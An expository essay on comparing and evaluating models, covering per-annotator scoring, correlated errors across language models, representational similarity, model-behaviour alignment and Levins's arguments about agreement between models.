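Perspectivist researchers in language processing keep the disagreements between annotators instead of replacing them with a majority vote. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which systems had to predict how each individual annotator would label a text. With yes-or-no labels, the error for one text is

error = (1/a) Σ |t(k) − p(k)|

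Here, a is the number of annotators, t(k) is annotator k's label (1 for yes, 0 for no), and p(k) is the system's prediction for that annotator. If three of five annotators call a review favourable and two don't, a system that predicts "favourable" for all five matches the majority but has an error of 0.4.

The average over annotators can still hide a viewpoint that a system predicts badly. If a system is wrong 5% of the time for nine annotators and 50% of the time for a tenth, its average error is only 9.5%. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found that, across many datasets, systems generally did better on annotators who tended to agree with others. Annotators who had labelled more texts were not clearly easier to predict. Researchers should report each annotator's error as well as the average.

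Perspectivist scoring avoids choosing a single correct answer, but it still uses each annotator's labels as an answer key, so a model can't get credit for a reasonable grouping that none of the annotators had in mind. A contrast can reveal such a grouping, though someone still has to judge whether it is reasonable.

A broader proposal comes from Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational hermeneutics*. Hermeneutics is the theory and practice of interpretation. Kommers and colleagues are concerned with systems that generate text, images and other cultural works, and compare marking such output right or wrong to asking whether *Anna Karenina* is a better novel than *Jane Eyre*. Any answer depends on the assumptions behind it. They propose three changes to benchmarks:

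- **Test repeatedly.** A single prompt gives an unreliable picture, and some behaviour only appears over several turns of a conversation. Evaluators should also look at individual cases as well as averages.
- **Include people.** Evaluators should study what people and systems produce together. In tests for harm, for example, some problems such as overreliance only become visible when someone is using the system.
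- **Measure context.** Evaluators should ask whether a response is appropriate in a particular cultural setting. One existing benchmark contrasts the social norms of Chinese and American viewers of AI-generated videos.

The article is a proposal with examples from other people's work, so it doesn't show that such benchmarks lead to better systems. Someone also has to decide which people and settings to include. But it identifies a gap in distance tables, which don't show what happens when people use a model. Two chatbots could arrange a set of texts almost identically and still have very different effects on someone who talks to them for an hour.

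### Whether a comparison can count as an evaluation

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that explaining how a model works can be a way of evaluating it, provided the explanation is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rated four families of interpretation methods, and none clearly met all three standards. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, failed on reproducibility. In one case, a feature for refusing requests, found in chat-formatted text, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

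Some work in the humanities does not aim to meet such standards. The essay *Interpretable Outputs* (2021) distinguishes playful computational readings, which nobody expects to be falsifiable, from empirical claims about data. Stine and Deitrick want their framework to support rigorous claims about models, so it is fair to apply Lee and colleagues' standards to it.

A claim is **falsifiable** if a test could prove it wrong. One example is the claim that going from 100 to 200 topics matters little more than changing the seed. A much larger distance between models of the two sizes would have refuted it. Stine and Deitrick's broader idea of adding up all plausible perspectives is not falsifiable, because nothing determines which perspectives are plausible.

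A finding is **reproducible** if it still holds when someone repeats the analysis or changes it slightly. Stine and Deitrick published their code, used several seeds and checked their results with a second structural distance, but they used only one collection, so their work only partly meets this standard.

**Predictive** means the finding implies something about cases nobody has examined yet. Stine and Deitrick haven't tested any predictions, but their results suggest some. For example, if models with 15, 30 and 50 topics do form a family of similar arrangements, a new model with 40 topics should be closer to them than to a model with 500. Other comparisons have already passed this kind of test, as ModelDiff did with the spider webs.

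Predictions also help when several explanations fit the same results. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contains only male doctors and no other men. If a unit responds to all of them, nobody can tell from this data whether it responds to doctors or to men. A sentence about a man who isn't a doctor would help decide between the two explanations.

### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

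Lee and colleagues also point out that two models can behave identically while relying on very different mechanisms. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee identical behavior. Suppose an editor labels 1,000 album reviews as political or not, and two classifiers match those labels equally often. Classifier A calls a review political if it describes lyrics about government, and Classifier B does so if it describes the musician as an activist.

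| Number of reviews | Lyrics about government | Activist musician | Editor's "political" labels | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Yes | Yes | 300 | Political | Political |
| 100 | Yes | No | 50 | Political | Not political |
| 100 | No | Yes | 50 | Not political | Political |
| 500 | No | No | 0 | Not political | Not political |

Each classifier disagrees with the editor on 100 reviews, so both would score 90% accuracy on a benchmark. More detailed scores would not distinguish them either, because both wrongly label 50 reviews political and miss 50 that the editor considers political.

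A contrast would show that the two classifiers group the reviews quite differently. They disagree on 200 of the 1,000 reviews, the most possible for two classifiers with 90% accuracy. A researcher can make a distance table for each classifier by setting the distance between two reviews to 0 if it gives them the same label and to 1 if it doesn't. The two tables differ for 32% of pairs. Each differs from the editor's table for only 18% of pairs, so both classifiers are closer to the editor than to each other. Shuffling the reviews in one table would give a difference of about 50%, so the two classifiers still have a good deal in common. Comparing retrained copies of each classifier would show how much of the 32% could be due to chance.

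The researcher could then read the 200 reviews and find that Classifier A bases its labels on the lyrics and Classifier B on the musician. *Interpretable Outputs* recommends publishing a classifier's weights and probabilities along with its accuracy, which might reveal the same difference if the weights are easy to read. A historian of songwriting would probably prefer Classifier A, and a historian of musicians' activism Classifier B.

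The benchmark can reveal an error that the contrast would not. If a programming mistake swapped Classifier A's two labels, its accuracy would fall from 90% to 10%, but its distance table would not change because the same reviews would still be grouped together.

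## What a contrast between models can and cannot establish

A contrast between models can miss an error as basic as a swapped pair of labels, so researchers have to be careful about what they conclude from it. The evidence supports only claims about how much changing a particular decision changed particular relations, for the objects, measures and comparison set used.

Stine and Deitrick limit their claims to their album reviews, their two measures and the decisions that all their models share. Their result on topic counts therefore applies to 1,000 Pitchfork reviews, with Jensen-Shannon divergence between reviews, Procrustes distance between tables and ten seeds per setting. Under those conditions, going from 100 to 200 topics moved the reviews by 0.27 on average, while a new seed moved them by 0.25 to 0.26. Someone who used court records or a neighbour score might get a different result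 without contradicting this one.

Readers usually want to know something more general, such as whether models that agree are right, or whether the model closest to people's judgements works the way people do. A contrast between models provides much weaker evidence on these questions.

### Agreement between models

If all ninety topic models put the same two album reviews close together, we might take this as good evidence that the reviews are similar. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) makes the classic argument for this reasoning. Levins pointed out that every model of a population contains artificial assumptions, so a biologist can't be sure whether a result comes from the biology or from a simplification. He proposed using several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways, so that "our truth is the intersection of independent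 lies." If the models all lead to the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

One of Levins's examples was the claim that species in unpredictable environments evolve to use a wider range of conditions. It followed from a model with two kinds of environment, one with a continuous range of environments, and one that included simple genetics.

Levins also described a case where agreement was misleading. Two models implied that species able to multiply faster have smaller average populations. In both, however, a high growth rate also made a population crash faster whenever it exceeded what the environment could support, which nobody had intended. A small change to the simpler model reverses the result:

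dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K − px

Here x is the size of the population, r its growth rate, K the number the environment can support, and p the rate of loss to an added predator. The population settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. If p is 0.1, increasing r from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the population from 0.5K to 0.8K.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected to the argument's logic. If we know that one of the models is true, anything they all imply must be true. But if they are all false, or we don't know whether any is true, their agreement doesn't prove their shared conclusion.

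Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that most models are partly true. Each consists of a core C, which all the models share, and a part V that varies. If C and V₁ imply a result R, C and V₂ imply it too, and so on, then

C and (V₁ or V₂ or V₃ …) imply R

If the variable parts cover every plausible alternative, C alone implies R. Researchers still need observations to determine whether C is true.

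This seems the right way to read agreement between the ninety topic models. They differ in seed and number of topics, and they share a core that includes LDA and the word counts. If they all place two reviews together, the result doesn't depend on the seed or the number of topics, but it may well depend on the word counts, which can be almost the same for a sincere review and a sarcastic one.

Climate scientists have a similar problem, since they can't yet check predictions about the distant future. Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, concluded that agreement between the climate models of the time didn't show that a prediction was likely to be true, or even justify significantly more confidence in it, though such arguments may work better in other fields. Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, attributes the problem to the questions rather than the models,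 arguing that agreement is a reliable sign only when the competing hypotheses exclude one another. In the example with four album reviews, "the reviews form groups by genre" and "the reviews form groups by verdict" are both true, so ten models agreeing on genre would be no evidence against grouping by verdict.

### Shared errors in language models

For questions with known answers, researchers can measure how often models agree on something false. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this with two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions:

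| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors than other pairs. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and, where known, design and size. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two. Kim and colleagues report that concurrent work by Goel and colleagues, using a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

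Random guessing is a low baseline for judging agreement between models, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory study, lists shared biases from training, shared misconceptions and flawed questions as possible causes of agreement on wrong answers. Whatever the cause, a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than independent confirmation.

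A majority vote among models does not establish which answer is correct. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

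Combining models from different companies may also help less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

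If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of false claims. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their activations, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. At those correlations, the two models in the example would both accept 4.2% and 3.3% of false claims, respectively. In the study, pairs of models both accepted 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% between them. With another method of reading the activations, the share was slightly higher between families than within them. A model from another family may make less similar errors but more of them, which can cancel the benefit of the lower correlation.

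### Similar structure and similar behaviour

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) proved that similar representations are sufficient, in a specific sense, for two models to behave similarly, but not necessary.

They call two representations Z₁ and Z₂ functionally similar for a task Y if neither adds any information about the answers to what the other already provides:

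I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

Two representations are representationally similar if they preserve the same information about the input, such as a review. They then also preserve the same information about anything that can be worked out from the review, such as its genre. But two representations can preserve the same information about genre without preserving the same information about the review. One model might record each review's genre and verdict, and another its genre and length. Both would be equally useful for identifying genres, but they would arrange the reviews differently.

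To test this, Almudévar and Ortega used stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained link. They compared the stitched network's accuracy with the second network's. They stitched in both directions, because one network may contain all of another's information and more. The study covered 58 image models and 12,459 pairs of layers. When the representations were almost perfectly similar, the stitched networks nearly always kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low similarity did too.

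The proof has conditions that a typical contrast doesn't meet. It requires perfect similarity, so it guarantees nothing when two distance tables have a correlation of 0.97, because the remaining difference could involve the reviews that matter for a task. It also requires each model to represent a given input the same way every time. Finally, if the link between the models is restricted to one kind, such as linear, then applying two links of that kind in a row must give another of the same kind.

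The result also concerns what a suitable final stage could extract from a representation, which may differ from what the model outputs. For example, a classifier with swapped labels has the same information as the original, and a link that swaps the labels back makes the two equivalent. The experiments covered only image classifiers, none of them transformers, and compared networks of the same broad type. Anyone who needs to know whether two models behave alike on a task should therefore test them on that task.

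### When the closest model is the wrong one

Suppose a historian shows critics three album reviews at a time, asks which is the odd one out, and looks for the topic model that best predicts their answers. It would be natural to conclude that this model organizes reviews in the way critics do. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this kind of inference with photographs, using simulated participants so that they knew the right answer:

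1. They took 20 image models and 4.5 million answers from people who had picked the odd one out of three photographs.
2. They fitted a linear transformation to each model so that it predicted these answers as well as possible, and adjusted its randomness to match the variability of people's answers.
3. They used one of the fitted models to generate artificial answers.
4. They went back to the original 20 models, fitted each of them to the artificial answers, and tested their predictions on new images.
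5. They checked whether the model that had generated the answers also predicted them best.

In a model's predictions, the probability that photograph a is the odd one out depends on how similar the other two are:

P(a) = w(b,c) / ( w(a,b) + w(a,c) + w(b,c) )

The weight w of a pair is exp(S/T), where S is the similarity between the two photographs and T controls the randomness. Avitan and Golan repeated the test 30 times with each of the 20 models as the source, for 600 simulations at each amount of data. Guessing would find the right model 5% of the time.

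| Artificial answers used for fitting | How often the right model won |
|---|---|
| Thousands | Under 20% |
| 100,000 | Under 50% |
| 4.2 million | Under 80% |

With 30 candidate models instead of 20, the rate levelled off near 70%. The mistakes also followed a pattern. One version of CLIP often won when another model had generated the answers, and four of the 20 models had an average rank below second place on their own data.

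Much of the problem seems to come from fitting, which moves all the models towards the human pattern and hides differences between them. Less flexible fitting made the right model easier to identify but made the models worse at predicting people's answers. These rates apply to one task and one set of models. Real studies have a further difficulty, because the process that produced the answers, a person's mind, isn't among the candidate models.

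Comparing the original distance tables avoids this problem because it involves no fitting. A historian who fits topic models to critics' answers should first run the same kind of simulation with those models. Avitan and Golan also suggest choosing items on which the models disagree. In the example with four reviews, Model 1 groups A with B by genre, so it would pick C as the odd one out among A, B and C. Model 2 groups A with C by verdict, so it would pick B. This one question can tell the two models apart. Models 1 and 3 pick the same review from every set of three, so no odd-one-out question can distinguish them.

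### Whether two models share a mechanism

Models can also give the same results by different methods. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (March 2026), Sun and Toneva built networks whose methods they knew. Each network had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Of the six methods they used, four sorted the list and checked the result, and two looked for duplicates by counting. They made 100 variants of a network for each method, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate.

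Their test compares a network both with a variant that uses the same method and with a network whose method may be different. If q is the share of comparisons in which the variant's representations are the closer ones, then

congruity = 1 − |2q − 1|

If both networks use the same method, the variant has no advantage, so q is 0.5 and congruity is 1. If the variant is always closer, congruity is 0. Congruity was high between networks with the same method, averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting methods, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting.

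Sun and Toneva then studied two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier research had found that the two families use different mechanisms to complete such sentences. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

Comparing whole sets of variants can indicate whether two models share a mechanism, but not what that mechanism is. Someone could correctly group the sorting networks without learning that they sort. Making variants of the language models also required knowing which of their parts didn't matter for the task, which the researchers learned from earlier work on the mechanisms. The method becomes less informative if networks with the same mechanism can differ greatly, because similar representations are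 then little evidence of whether the mechanisms match.

An ordinary contrast compares one model with another and provides even less information about mechanism. Stine and Deitrick don't see this as a failure, since they aim to compare how models interpret texts without having to study the models' internal workings.

### How near-copies change the consensus

Whether a model looks typical or unusual depends on the models it is compared with. For the example with four reviews, the table gives each model's average correlation with all the others, before and after adding exact copies of Model 2.

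| | Original three models | One copy of Model 2 added | Two copies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (genre) | 0.26 | 0.03 | −0.09 |
| Model 2 (verdict) | −0.39 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Model 3 (genre) | 0.31 | 0.09 | −0.02 |

Model 2 starts as the outlier and ends as the most typical model, so the apparent consensus moves from genre to verdict, even though the correlations between the original three models stay the same. A claim about how two particular models compare is therefore safer than a claim about which model is typical.

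Real collections of models often contain near-copies. In the HELM data, Kim and colleagues found two Llama models, one built from the other, that gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli's finding that nine leading language models, used as a panel of judges, provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

Removing similar models helps, but the result depends on how similar two models must be before one is removed. A strict rule would remove only the copies of Model 2 and restore the genre consensus. A looser rule would also treat Model 3 as a near-copy of Model 1, leaving one model for genre and one for verdict, with no consensus. Researchers should therefore report which models they compared and how they removed duplicates.

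### Measuring the measures

The choice of structural distance is also a modelling decision. A researcher can examine it by checking whether two structural distances give similar results for many pairs of models. But this requires a measure of how similar the results are, and that measure could itself be compared with others. Stine and Deitrick accept that some decision always remains unexamined.

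The same is true of science in general. Scorzato (2024) argues in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that any estimate of a model's error depends on assumptions that data can't fully justify, because infinitely many models fit the same data and make different predictions. Physicists tested Newton's laws for over two centuries before discovering that the laws don't always hold.

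Levins dealt with a small version of this problem in 1966. Ecologists wanted a number B for the breadth of a species' niche, and two formulas met their requirements:

log B = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

1/B = Σ p(i)²

p(i) is the share of the species found on resource i. If a species divides equally between two resources, both formulas give a breadth of 2. If the split is 90% to 10%, the first gives 1.38 and the second gives 1.22. In data on Puerto Rican fruit flies, *Drosophila melanogaster* had a broader niche than one unnamed species by the first formula (14.4 against 13.9) but a narrower one by the second (10.5 against 12.0). Levins considered neither formula the true one and recommended reporting both.

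Researchers can likewise check whether a claim holds under each structural distance. In the example with four reviews, Model 2 was the outlier under correlation, CKA and shared nearest neighbours. We can see this without calculating how similar the three measures are to each other. If a claim holds under one measure but fails under another, the researcher should say so.

Researchers still have to decide which measures to try, and the purpose of the study can guide that choice. Almudévar and Ortega reject a universal measure and ask researchers to choose which transformations to treat as harmless. In their tests, allowing any linear transformation made every pair of layers look more similar than allowing only rotation did.

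### Whether every model is as good as any other

Even when no score can identify the right model, a researcher can reject many models without deciding on a correct grouping.

Some models contradict themselves. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If a model accepts both, we know it is wrong about one of them, even if we don't know which. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs. In ten pairs they both accept the false claim, and in six of those ten they both accept the true claim as well. We can detect the shared error in those six pairs without any labels, but the other four look like ordinary agreement.

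A similar test would work for a language model that compares album reviews. A researcher could ask it whether review A is more similar to B than to C, and separately whether A is more similar to C than to B. If the model outputs yes both times, its judgments are incoherent. A model that groups reviews by genre and one that groups them by verdict would each pass, even though their groupings differ. The test can't detect a model that is consistently wrong, and it doesn't apply to LDA, because a distance table gives only one answer to each question.

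For topic models, stability is a more useful test. If a group of reviews appears with one seed but not with nine others, it is probably an accident of training. Instability is harder to interpret, because some runs might group the reviews by genre and others by verdict. The average distance between seeds would then be large even though both groupings make sense. A map of the runs would show two clusters in that case, and a more even scatter if the differences were mostly random.

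Researchers can also set requirements before looking at the results. Levins accepted two measures of niche breadth but required, for example, that a species using two resources unequally have a breadth between 1 and 2. Counting the resources fails this requirement because the count is 2 even for a species that depends almost entirely on one of them. Similarly, a music historian could decide in advance to reject any model that doesn't place reviews of an album and its reissue close together.

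Models 1 and 2 could both pass such tests, and contrasting them can't show that grouping reviews by genre is better than grouping them by verdict. The choice depends on what the historian wants to study. A model that arranged the reviews by length would also be coherent and stable, and a distance table alone wouldn't rule it out. The historian could still reject it, because a review's length reveals little about the music.
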